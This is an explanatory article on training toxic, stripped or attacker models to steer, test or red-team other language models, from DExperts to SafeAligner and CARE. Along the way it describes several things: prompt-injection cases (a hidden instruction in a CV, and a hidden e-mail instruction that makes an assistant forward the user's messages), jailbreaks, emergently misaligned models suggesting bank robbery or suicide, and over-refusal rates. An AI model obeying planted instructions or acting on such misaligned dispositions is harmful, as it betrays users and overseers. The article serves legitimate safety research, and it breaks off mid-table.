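# Building Intentionally Harmful Models to Make Other Models Safer

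## What is a deliberately harmful model, and why build one for safety?

A deliberately harmful model is an AI model that researchers have purposely made toxic, unsafe, misaligned (at odds with what its developers want) or hostile in order to protect or test another model. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) made one by further training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 160,000 online comments that human annotators had marked as toxic. As an ordinary copy of GPT-2 chose each word, they lowered the odds of words that the toxic model rated more likely than a clean counterpart did, which made the ordinary copy's text less toxic.

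A year earlier, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had measured the problem in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They gave five language models the first halves of sentences from the web and had each model finish every sentence 25 times. Even when the first half was harmless, the chance that at least one of the 25 endings was toxic ranged from 44% to 60%, depending on the model. An automated scorer judged the toxicity, and such scorers tend to overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority. Gehman and colleagues attributed much of the problem to the training text, a good deal of which was offensive.

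How a second, worse model could help with this takes a little vocabulary to explain.

### How a language model chooses its words

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. That score is the token's logit. A standard function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

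Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary held only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 73% and 27%. Subtracting 2 from the first logit would swap them. The software draws one token from these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new logits for the next position. So anyone with access to the logits can change what a model writes without changing the model itself, as Liu and colleagues did.

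The model computes the logits using its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In practice, the weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The procedure is the same whatever the examples contain. When Gehman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on non-toxic web text, its chance of producing a toxic ending after a harmless opening fell from 48% to 23%. They also fine-tuned a copy on toxic text, purely for comparison, and its chance rose to 77%.

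Today's chat models also go through safety training, which teaches them to refuse or redirect harmful requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that penalises answers for breaking its safety policies, with larger penalties for worse breaches. Among safe answers, the reward is higher for more helpful ones, and an informative refusal that offers a safe alternative counts as helpful. Too much of this kind of training makes a model over-refuse, which means it rejects harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Refusal is a learned behaviour stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, and further training can weaken it.

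Refusals do little against prompt injection, because the user hasn't asked for anything wrong. Instead, an attacker puts instructions in text the model will read, hoping the model will follow them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's screening system to approve the application. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar attack by e-mail, in which hidden text instructs an AI assistant to forward the user's messages to a stranger. The attacker can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes and steal messages wherever an assistant follows the hidden instruction.

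The weakness comes from how language models work. A model predicts the next token from all the text it is given, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as material to work on. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix this completely, although programmers have largely solved SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Developers can still train models to resist attacks, but doing so requires a large and varied supply of them.

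### The instruments, sorted by job

Researchers use harmful models to subtract, to attack, and to test safeguards or supply data for them.

| Job | Instrument | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract | Anti-expert | Researchers train a model on unwanted text and subtract its preferences from another model's while that model writes. |
| Subtract | Weight subtraction | Researchers fine-tune a copy of a model on harmful examples, record how the weights changed (the task vector), and subtract that change from a model's weights. |
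| Attack | Red-team generator, or attacker | A model learns to write inputs that make another model, the defender, fail; developers then train the defender to resist them. |
| Test or supply data | Stripped model | A model that no longer refuses shows what it could do without safeguards, or writes harmful examples on request. |
| Test or supply data | Model organism | Researchers give a model a known flaw, then check whether their methods can find or remove it. |

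The toxic GPT-2 of 2021 was an anti-expert. Using an anti-expert is a form of contrastive decoding, which chooses each next token by comparing the scores given by two models, or by one model under two prompts. GPT-Red is a recent and much larger example of an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes it as a model trained to break other models, chiefly by prompt injection, so that developers can harden them before release.

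One kind of stripped model, the unsafe variant, is a copy of a chat model with its safety training removed, reversed or never applied. Another, the helpful-only model, is a developer's internal version, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. According to *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025), leading AI companies widely use helpful-only models for red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults) and for checking alignment. One way to check is to compare a safety-trained model with its helpful-only version. If their harmful answers look alike, the safety training has failed somewhere.

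*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied three model organisms, fine-tuned in medicine, finance and sports. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, with eight answers to each, the models gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time. Those rates are high, but most of the answers were not misaligned, so a model built to be harmful can still seem normal in a short conversation.

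The table is organized by purpose because the same model can serve more than one. An unsafe variant built for testing will also serve as the model to subtract, and an attacker built to make a defender more robust can also test finished products.

### Harmful, stripped and prompted models

How someone made the model matters as much as the job it does. A model trained towards harm, a model that has only lost its refusals, and a capable ordinary model prompted to play the attacker behave differently and pose different dangers.

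The best evidence for distinguishing harmful models from stripped ones comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025), which tested a helpful-only version of the chat model GPT-4o. The model's makers had filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of its training data and then trained it to answer every query. It scored 7% for misalignment on 44 questions that might draw out malicious or illegal suggestions. The misaligned answers fell in a few narrow areas, and some were serious, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. The model showed no general malice on the other questions.

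Then they fine-tuned it on synthetic requests and answers that gave wrong advice in one domain at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned, even on questions unrelated to the advice. So did the ordinary, safety-trained GPT-4o after the same fine-tuning. One copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested that a user who wanted money quickly rob a bank. Fine-tuning on correct advice had no such effect. In this model, at least, removing refusals and instilling malice could each happen without the other.

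This distinction is not always clear. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, but rewarded bad answers instead of supplying examples of them. The helpful-only version ended up substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one, so a stripped model may be easier to push further in some kinds of training. "Stripped" is also best read as a matter of degree, because the helpful-only o3-mini still refused in some domains, and Anthropic describes its own helpful-only version in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having reduced harmlessness training.

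A stripped model keeps the full ability of the model it came from. Anthropic had its helpful-only Mythos 5.1 run two covert influence campaigns on simulated social media platforms, one to depress turnout for a candidate and one to inflame social divisions. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 points. The fully trained version refused to take part, so the scores show how competent a model can be at a task it refuses. Other copies of Claude played the audience, so the scores are weak evidence of whether real people would have changed their minds, and Anthropic calls the result inconclusive on that point.

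A prompted attacker is a model instructed to act as an attacker, with no change to its weights. It plays the role only while the prompt is in place, and any refusals it learned may get in the way. It may also be less effective than a trained attacker. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with a prompted GPT-5.5, a strong general model, on ten scenarios in which the attacker had to make a coding agent leak sensitive data. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, yet it succeeded in more of them and used fewer tokens. The test was small and OpenAI designed it, but the result suggests that training added skill that a prompt could not elicit.

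These models pose different risks if stolen. Someone who steals a prompted attacker's prompt gets a page of text they could probably have written themselves, for use with a model that others can already access. A stripped model will assist with harmful requests, so the risk depends on how capable it is and who is using it. A model trained towards harm has that disposition, and sometimes a specialised skill, in its weights, so it may do damage even when its user doesn't intend any. The risk from such a model still depends heavily on its capability. The toxic GPT-2 of 2021 could do little beyond writing abuse, while a recent attacker can get an AI agent to reveal private data.

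### The reason for building one, and the worry

The basic reason to build a harmful model is that examples of harm are easier to find and learn from than a complete account of good behaviour. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) write in *Large Language Model Unlearning* that harmful examples, which come from user reports and red teams, are "much easier and cheaper to collect" than the helpful, often human-written ones that standard training from human feedback requires. Their method trains a model directly to stop producing harmful outputs and needs no separate harmful model. But the same reasoning applies to harmful models, since one can be thought of as a collection of bad examples condensed into a form that another model can use. Liu and colleagues got a useful effect from toxic and clean training sets of only about 650 comments each.

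Clean comments outnumbered toxic ones by almost nine to one in the collection that Liu and colleagues drew on, but bad text is still easier to obtain because people can recognise it. Most people can tell whether a comment is abusive, whereas nobody can write down the right reply to every request. Attacks are also easier to judge when success is clearly defined. Each of the scenarios on which OpenAI trained GPT-Red specifies what the attacker controls and what counts as a successful attack, so a program can score millions of attempts. Human red-teamers find good attacks too, but they cannot write them in the volume and variety that training needs.

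Yao and colleagues argue that learning from bad examples is most appealing when resources are limited and stopping bad output matters more than producing good output. The same condition applies to harmful models.

The basic worry is that a deliberately harmful model is itself dangerous. A model that scores toxic words accurately enough to steer another model away from them can also steer it towards them, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that their method could be used to generate hateful text automatically. The problem grows as these models improve, because a model that finds weaknesses nobody else can find would be useful to a criminal for the same reason it is useful to a developer.

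Developers and outside researchers have drawn different conclusions from this. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys, so that hostile actors can't get access to what it calls the model's "malicious capabilities". Zhao and Dong saw a drawback to such secrecy, which left researchers outside the large companies without helpful-only models for studying alignment failures. To fill the gap, they introduced Jinx, a helpful-only variant of popular open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download).

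## How does an anti-expert steer another model away from harm?

The toxic GPT-2 of 2021 is still the simplest case of a harmful model being used to make another safer, because its whole contribution is a subtraction that fits on one line. Liu and colleagues called their method DExperts, for "decoding-time experts". The work is now dated because its models were small, could only continue a piece of text, and had not learned to refuse requests, but later methods use the same subtraction with small changes.

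### The rule

At every step, three models read the text so far. The base model is the one whose writing people will see, and its weights stay as they are. The anti-expert is the toxic copy of GPT-2, and the expert is its clean counterpart, fine-tuned on inoffensive comments from the same collection. DExperts combines the three models' logits for each token:

$$\tilde{z} = z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

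Here $z$ is the base model's logit for a token, $z^{+}$ is the expert's and $z^{-}$ is the anti-expert's. The bracket is positive when the expert scores the token higher than the anti-expert does, and negative when it scores the token lower. $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and at zero the base model's output is unchanged.

Because the softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit, adding logits multiplies probabilities and subtracting them divides. The rule therefore has a second form:

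$$\tilde{P} \propto P\left(\frac{P^{+}}{P^{-}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$\propto$ means that the software rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a token is ten times as likely under the toxic model as under the clean one, the rule divides its base probability by ten when $\alpha = 1$ and by a hundred when $\alpha = 2$, before rescaling.

For a worked example, imagine that only a kind word, a neutral word and an insult could come next, and set $\alpha$ to 1.

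| | Kind word | Neutral word | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base logit | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Expert logit | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Anti-expert logit | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| New logit | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Probability before steering | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| Probability after steering | 86% | 12% | 3% |
| Probability with the anti-expert alone | 79% | 11% | 11% |

The insult starts with the same logit as the kind word. Its new logit is 2 + (0.5 − 3) = −0.5, and its probability falls from about 42% to about 3%. The neutral word's logit doesn't change, because the clean and toxic models assign it the same value. Its probability falls slightly, but only because the kind word's probability rises so much.

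The last row replaces the expert with the base model, so the rule becomes $(1+\alpha)z - \alpha z^{-}$. The insult's probability is now about 11%. The base model scores the insult higher than the clean model does, so the gap between the base model and the anti-expert is smaller.

Comparing the anti-expert with the expert keeps the DExperts rule from penalising ordinary words. Toxic comments are mostly ordinary English, so the anti-expert scores many harmless words highly too. It might give "the" a logit of 3, the same as the insult, and a simpler penalty based on the anti-expert alone would lower both equally. The DExperts rule leaves the score of "the" almost unchanged, because the expert also gives it a logit of about 3 and the difference is close to zero.

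Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) ran into the same problem in *Contrastive Decoding*, where they tried to make text less repetitive by penalising tokens to which a small, weak model gave high probability. The weak model had still learned plenty of correct grammar and spelling. In one of their examples, "unicorn" splits into the tokens "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both the strong and the weak model gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the contrast between them was almost zero, and ranking tokens by contrast alone would have put a wrong ending first. DExperts is less exposed to this problem because it uses its ratio to adjust the base model's probability, not to replace it.

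The comparison can also detect toxicity that no single word carries. In Liu and colleagues' example, "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", a toxic model gives more weight to "her" than to "his" as the next word, though neither would appear on a list of banned words. When Gehman and colleagues barred GPT-2 from using a list of profanities and slurs, its chance of producing a toxic ending after a harmless opening fell only from 48% to 43%.

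### Why the candidates come from the base model

The ratio of two tiny probabilities can be very large. In another example from Li and colleagues, the strong model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of about three in a billion, and the weak model gave it a probability about 37,500 times smaller. "NetMessage" therefore ranked above every sensible word when tokens were scored by this ratio alone.

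Multiplying by the base probability does not reliably fix this. With those numbers and $\alpha = 2$, the anti-expert-only rule gives "NetMessage" a weight of about 4 before rescaling, while a token on which the two models agree has a weight of at most 1.

Before steering, DExperts keeps only the base model's most likely tokens, just enough to cover 90% of the probability. The expert and anti-expert can then reorder these tokens but can't add others. Li and colleagues make a similar cut, keeping tokens at least a tenth as likely as the strong model's top token.

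The cut protects fluency but makes the method somewhat less safe. If the base model gave an insult a 95% probability, the insult would be the only candidate left, and no anti-expert could remove it. This is a bigger concern after a hostile opening than after a harmless one. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 produced at least one toxic ending for 88% of toxic openings, but the main DExperts experiment used only non-toxic openings.

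### What it did for GPT-2

In that experiment, Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, with $\alpha$ set to 2. They generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic openings from Gehman and colleagues' RealToxicityPrompts collection. Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1.

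The table below gives two toxicity measures. Average maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each opening, averaged over all openings. The next column gives the share of openings with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. Perplexity measures how badly a larger model, GPT-2 XL, predicts the text, so a lower figure suggests more fluent writing. The variety column counts distinct three-token sequences relative to length, and higher is better.

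| Version | Average maximum toxicity | At least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Further training on clean web text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi, an earlier steering method | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| Anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
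| Full DExperts, small pair | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.83 |
| Full DExperts, medium pair | 0.307 | 12.5% | 32.5 | 0.84 |
| Full DExperts, large pair | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The anti-expert accounts for much of the reduction in toxicity. With the large pair, the full method lowers average maximum toxicity by 0.213. Steering with the anti-expert alone lowers it by 0.175, about four-fifths as much, while generating text with the clean expert alone lowers it by 0.042. The comparison is a little unfair to the clean expert, which here replaces the base model instead of steering it, and Liu and colleagues did not report a version that steered with the expert alone. Even so, training on 1.4 million inoffensive comments left the clean expert nearly as likely as plain GPT-2 to write something offensive.

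The clean expert mainly improves the quality of the writing. Without it, perplexity rises to 52 and the text becomes noticeably more repetitive, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a less effective contrast. The anti-expert differs from the base model in both its toxicity and its comment-section style, so when the base model stands in for the expert, the subtraction penalises both. An expert trained on clean comments shares that style, so most of the style cancels out and the subtraction mainly penalises toxicity.

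Subtracting a bad model also works less well when the goal requires more than avoiding bad output. Avoidance is usually enough for toxicity, since most non-toxic sentences are acceptable, but a sentence can avoid being negative without being positive. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of steering on sentiment, using models trained on positive and negative film reviews and openings that GPT-2 always continued negatively. Steering toward the positive model and away from the negative one made 36% of the continuations positive. Steering away from the negative model alone made only 4% positive, though at a lower steering strength.

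The size of the anti-expert mattered little. The models in the small pair, with 124 million weights each, lowered toxicity slightly more than those in the large pair but made the text somewhat less fluent. The method also worked with limited access to the model being steered. Liu and colleagues applied the large pair to Ada, a version of GPT-3 that they could use only through OpenAI's service, which returned scores for only the 100 most likely tokens. The share of openings with a toxic continuation still fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

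Human judges saw a smaller improvement. For 120 of the openings, Liu and colleagues showed people pairs of continuations and asked which was less toxic. The judges picked the steered text over plain GPT-2's 10% more often than the reverse, and rated the two equally fluent. This is consistent with the table, which reports the worst of 25 attempts, because the judges saw continuations picked at random, most of which are harmless even without steering. The judges' result is probably closer to what an ordinary reader would notice.

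### A toxic model made of a hundred vectors

DExperts needs two extra models. *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces DetoxiGen, which needs neither. It uses one model, the backbone, with its weights frozen, and learns 100 "virtual tokens" to place in front of the text. A virtual token is a list of numbers in the form the model uses internally for words, but it need not match a real word. Training on toxic comments changes only these lists, so the model still writes normally without them but continues any text in a toxic way when they come first.

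For GPT-2 Large, the virtual tokens contain about 128,000 numbers, compared with 774 million for a separate anti-expert, so a developer has to hold only one full model in memory. DetoxiGen also needs no clean comments, because the ordinary model serves as the comparison, as in the anti-expert-only version of DExperts. Using virtual tokens saves memory and training more than running time, since the backbone still has to process each step both with and without them.

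Niu and colleagues also moved the subtraction from logits to probabilities, which had worked better in their early trials:

$$\tilde{P} = P + \alpha\,(P - P^{-})$$

The software sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1, then rescales. The experiments used $\alpha = 5$, which turns the right-hand side into $6P - 5P^{-}$, so any token at least 1.2 times as likely under the toxic version as under the normal one gets a probability of 0. In the three-token example, this would rule out the insult, whereas DExperts only makes it rare.

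The reported scores are better than those for DExperts. Average maximum toxicity was 0.254 against 0.314, the share of openings with a toxic continuation was 11.5% against 12.8%, and perplexity was 27.5 against 32.4. But the toxicity comparison is unreliable, because the figures for DExperts and plain GPT-2 are exactly those published in 2021, and Perspective had changed since then. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts openings with Perspective in February 2023. The number that counted as toxic had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was unchanged.

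Niu and colleagues' tests show the same drift. When they ran unsteered GPT-2 Large on a separate set of 1,000 openings, it produced something toxic for 40% of them rather than 52%, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. DetoxiGen cut the share by about 71% from that lower starting point, while DExperts had cut it by about 75% under the older scoring. DetoxiGen reduced average maximum toxicity by 49%, compared with 40% for DExperts. These results suggest that a hundred vectors did roughly as well as two fully fine-tuned models. The gain in fluency is more certain, because perplexity doesn't depend on Perspective.

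DetoxiGen worked best when the toxic and normal versions were built on the same underlying model. GPT-2 XL produced something toxic for 12% of openings when steered by its own toxic version, and for 23% when steered by GPT-2 Small's. This seems to conflict with DExperts, where a small pair succeeded. A likely explanation is that the expert and anti-expert in DExperts were always the same size, so the quirks of a small model cancelled out. A mismatched pair in DetoxiGen differs in ability as well as toxicity, and the subtraction affects both.

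The method also reduced toxic output from Llama-2, a family of open-weight models from 2023. The share of openings with a toxic continuation fell from 28.5% to 10.4% for the version with 7 billion weights, and from 27.6% to 15.7% for the version with 70 billion.

### How far to trust the toxicity scores

Nearly all of these numbers depend on Perspective, which has problems besides its retraining. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool. They point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial dataset that was half toxic, so a score of 0.5 has no clear meaning for ordinary text. Jigsaw also kept no public record of versions, so nobody can now recover Perspective as it was in 2021.

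Comparisons within a single study are safer than comparisons across studies. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published outputs of DExperts and several rivals, and most of the methods kept their relative ranking. DExperts therefore probably did outperform its contemporaries, even if the exact figures are wrong.

Hartmann and colleagues overstate the case when they cite DExperts as an example of Perspective labelling the training data and then grading the models trained on it. Human annotators labelled the comments that Liu and colleagues used, and Perspective only selected the text for one of the rival methods. The training labels and Perspective are still loosely connected, because the comments came from a public competition that Jigsaw ran, and datasets of this kind usually share their labelling scheme with Perspective's own training data. If the annotators tended to mistake some harmless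 kind of speech for abuse, the anti-expert would learn the mistake and Perspective would give the steered model better scores for it.

There is good evidence of such mistakes. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) applied several other methods to a model with 1.4 billion weights and asked people to judge the results. The judges found that the methods reduced toxicity. But after the strongest methods were applied, they rated most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 as not toxic. When the model had trained on the most heavily filtered text, 30% of its continuations with a score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further at that point may only remove harmless sentences.

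Those sentences are disproportionately about minorities or written in their dialects. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how well detoxified versions of GPT-2 could predict non-toxic tweets. One method doubled the model's perplexity on tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and more than quadrupled it on tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Stronger steering widened the gap. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and with GeDi at high strength it was almost 400 times as high.

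Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misread it as abusive, and much real abuse targets minorities, so words for those groups often appear in toxic comments. They did not test DExperts, but it was trained on comments from the same competition, and nothing obvious in its rule prevents the same problem. If "gay" is more common in the toxic comments than in the clean ones, $P^{+}/P^{-}$ will tend to fall below 1 for that word, and the rule will suppress it in friendly sentences too. Liu and colleagues' human judges compared toxicity, fluency and relevance, which would not reveal that a topic had become rarer.

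Researchers will soon be unable to repeat the original measurements even with the current version of Perspective, because its last day is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which will let researchers compare a new scorer with the old one, but nobody will be able to use Perspective to score new output from a steered model.

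### What it takes to run

Steering with DExperts adds computing time to every token. On one graphics processor, plain GPT-2 Large needed 0.094 seconds for a continuation of up to 20 tokens. The small pair raised this to 0.186 seconds and the large pair to 0.334. Both were much faster than one rival method, which adjusted the model's internal state at each step and took 25 seconds, but a doubling would matter to a company serving millions of people. Building the toxic model takes little computing time by comparison. Fine-tuning the large anti-expert took 97 minutes, and its clean counterpart, which was trained on far more comments, took over 14 hours.

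The method also needs the base model's logits, or at least the scores of its most likely tokens, so it can't be used by someone who sees only the model's finished text. The models must share a vocabulary too, because the method subtracts scores token by token. If one model treats "unicorn" as a single token and another splits it in two, their scores for the word can't be matched. Niu and colleagues suggest steering only the tokens that two vocabularies have in common, but they did not test this. A developer who moves to a model with a different vocabulary therefore has to train a new anti-expert.

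The strength also has to be retuned for each model. *UNIDETOX* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) tested the anti-expert-only version on several larger models, using openings from a collection of subtly hateful text and a different toxicity scorer. On Falcon-7B, the method halved the share of openings with a toxic continuation, from 60% to 30%, but perplexity rose from 10.7 to 28.7. On the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, the share fell only from 58% to 45%, and fluency barely declined. At the same strength setting, perplexity rose to 69 on GPT-2 XL but was 26 on OPT-6.7B. None of these were chat models with safety training, for which the case for subtraction is rather different.

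Lu and colleagues did the subtraction once and saved the result as text. They made a toxic GPT-2 XL, used the contrast between it and the ordinary GPT-2 XL to generate a small set of passages, and fine-tuned other models on those passages. Text isn't tied to one model's vocabulary, so the same passages work for any model. The fine-tuned model runs at its normal speed because it doesn't need the toxic model running alongside it. With the stronger of two training settings, the share of openings for which Llama-2 produced a toxic continuation fell to 29%.

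Some of the benefit may have little to do with the toxic model. Falcon's share fell to 33% with the same passages, but it also fell to 46% when Lu and colleagues fine-tuned it on ordinary GPT-2 text, without any contrast. The stronger setting also made Llama-2's writing much more repetitive and lowered its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam from 42% to 36%, compared with 40% when using the anti-expert.

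## Does contrast with an unsafe variant help today's chat models?

GPT-2 needed steering because even a harmless opening could lead it to write abusive text. Chat models rarely do that, and they usually refuse plainly harmful requests. They are more likely to fail when given a jailbreak, a prompt that disguises or reframes a harmful request so that the model complies. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2024) measured the difference on two open-weight chat models. When asked plainly, Vicuna-7B complied with 8% of harmful requests and Llama-2-7B-chat with none. Under GCG, an automated attack that adds text to the request, the rates were 100% and 32%.

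Xu and colleagues found that even then, "Sorry" and other words that begin refusals were among Vicuna's top candidates for the first word of its reply, although "Sure" was by far the most probable. A model tends to continue as it began, so a defence may only need to make one of those refusal words the most probable.

The same small change can make a model refuse a harmless question. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe Qwen3-8B refusing a harmless question about killing in a video game. The refusal began with "I", which had a probability of 61%, while "Sure" had 0.4%. Contrast strong enough to turn "Sure" into "Sorry" after a jailbreak can also produce refusals like this one. A test that reports only how many attacks fail doesn't measure these mistaken refusals.

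### A safer expert for the first two tokens

SafeDecoding needs no harmful model, which makes it a useful baseline for methods that do. Xu and colleagues gave a chat model 36 harmful requests, used GPT-4 to keep only the replies that refused, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on them. This copy, the expert, refuses more readily than the original. For each of the first two tokens of a reply, the software finds at least five tokens that both models rank highly and rescores them:

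$$\tilde{P} = P + \alpha\,(P^{+} - P)$$

$P$ is the original model's probability for a token and $P^{+}$ is the expert's. This rule shifts token scores towards those of a safe model, much as DetoxiGen shifted them away from those of a toxic version of the model. Suppose a jailbreak makes the original model give "Sure" 90% and "Sorry" 5%, while the expert gives them 10% and 80%. With $\alpha = 3$, the setting in the experiments, "Sure" scores −1.5 and "Sorry" scores 2.3, so the reply begins with "Sorry". On an ordinary question the two models mostly agree, so the scores hardly change. After the first two tokens, the original model generates the rest of the reply without the expert.

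Across six kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate (measured as the share of replies without a refusal phrase) fell from 83% to 4% on Vicuna and from 10% to under 1% on Llama 2. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates responses to ordinary instructions out of ten, fell from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2. Generation took 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2.

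When only two tokens are steered, the model can refuse and then comply, which Xu and colleagues found in 31 of 250 replies. Their success measure would count such a reply as safe because it contains an apology. However, GPT-4's separate harm ratings also fell sharply, so most of the improvement on Vicuna is probably real.

A trained expert can also make an already cautious model refuse far too many harmless questions. Qi and colleagues tested SSD, a later method that uses such an expert, on questions that sound dangerous but aren't. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33% of them without any intervention and 72% with SSD, while its refusals of malicious requests rose from 99.3% to 99.9%. On Gemma 2 and Qwen3, SSD changed over-refusal by less than two percentage points, so the effect depends heavily on the model and the expert.

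### Adding a harmful model

SafeAligner is the closest chat-model equivalent of DExperts, with a safe model called the Sentinel and a harmful one called the Intruder. To create training data for both, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 until it would answer harmful questions, collected its answers, and had GPT-4 write safe answers to the same questions. They checked both sets by hand, kept 628 questions, and trained the Intruder on the harmful answers and the Sentinel on the safe ones. At each step of text generation, the software subtracts the Intruder's probabilities from the Sentinel's and mixes the difference into those of the model it protects.

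The table gives average safety scores under five jailbreaks, as judged by GPT-4, where 5 is completely safe. Self-Reminder adds text to the prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly.

| Defence | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | Phi-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.37 | 1.83 | 3.15 |
| Self-Reminder | 5.00 | 2.14 | 4.08 |
| SafeDecoding | 4.79 | 2.39 | 4.02 |
| SafeAligner | 4.92 | 4.24 | 4.82 |

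On Llama 3, a one-sentence reminder did slightly better than SafeAligner with its two extra models. On Qwen1.5, which is easier to jailbreak, SafeAligner did far better than both alternatives. It had little effect on ordinary answers. The largest drop was about 5%, for Qwen1.5 on a set of general questions.

These are the best results for a trained harmful model on chat models with safety training, but they don't show how much the Intruder contributed. SafeAligner beat SafeDecoding, which has only a safe expert, on all three models, but it also had many more training examples, used safe answers from GPT-4, and kept steering after the second token. Huang and colleagues' main follow-up tests varied model size and steering strength but always included the Intruder.

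Those tests did show that the helpers can be small. A Sentinel and an Intruder with half a billion weights each raised safety scores by more than 25% on Qwen1.5 models of four sizes, the largest with 7 billion weights. On Phi-3, generation took only 7% longer with SafeAligner, but that figure measures elapsed time and may not reflect extra hardware use.

Sometimes an existing model can serve as the unsafe variant, so nobody has to build one or keep it secret. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) pairs the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the base model Meta made it from, and penalises tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. The penalty kept the chat model's predictions further from the base model's throughout the reply, including the later part, which SafeDecoding does not change.

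### What happened when CARE used an uncensored copy

In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested an uncensored model more directly. They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct away from a publicly available copy with its refusals removed. They also prompted the copy to be dishonest and ignore moral and legal limits, so their results combine the effects of altered weights and a hostile prompt. The test questions came from BeaverTails, a benchmark of safety and answer quality.

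When contrast was applied to every token, raising its strength from 0 to 1 cut the share of harmful replies from 12.3% to 6.6%. But quality also collapsed, with Qwen's win rate against GPT-4o, as scored by a judge model, falling from 64.5% to almost zero on questions that needed no intervention.

Much of the damage probably comes from the formula, which differs from the one in DExperts:

$$\tilde{z} = z - \alpha z^{-}$$

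When the two models agree on a harmless question, $z^{-}$ equals $z$ and the new logit is $(1-\alpha)z$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, this halves every logit, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. At $\alpha = 1$, every logit becomes zero and the model chooses tokens at random. The anti-expert-only version of DExperts leaves the logits unchanged here. Hu and colleagues also subtract before limiting the choice to likely tokens, so nonsense tokens can become candidates. Their result is a good reason to avoid this rule at full strength, but it doesn't prove that contrast with a harmful model always ruins ordinary answers.

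CARE intervenes only after it detects harm in a reply. The software holds back the latest 40 tokens from the user. A guard model, trained to classify replies as harmful or harmless, checks the text after every 20 new tokens. If it finds harm, the software deletes the 40 tokens, returns the chat model to its earlier state, and rewrites the passage. It makes up to five attempts, and if all fail, it lets the reply continue anyway.

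Hu and colleagues compared several ways to rewrite the passage. Resampling generates the passage again. Reward guidance raises the scores of tokens that the guard rates as safe. Introspection prompts the chat model to criticise its own faulty reply, and the criticism becomes part of the new text. Quality is again the share of comparisons won against GPT-4o, and the last column shows the average number of tokens the user waits for.

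| Method | Harmful replies | Quality | Wait, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 10.1% | 58.3 | 66 |
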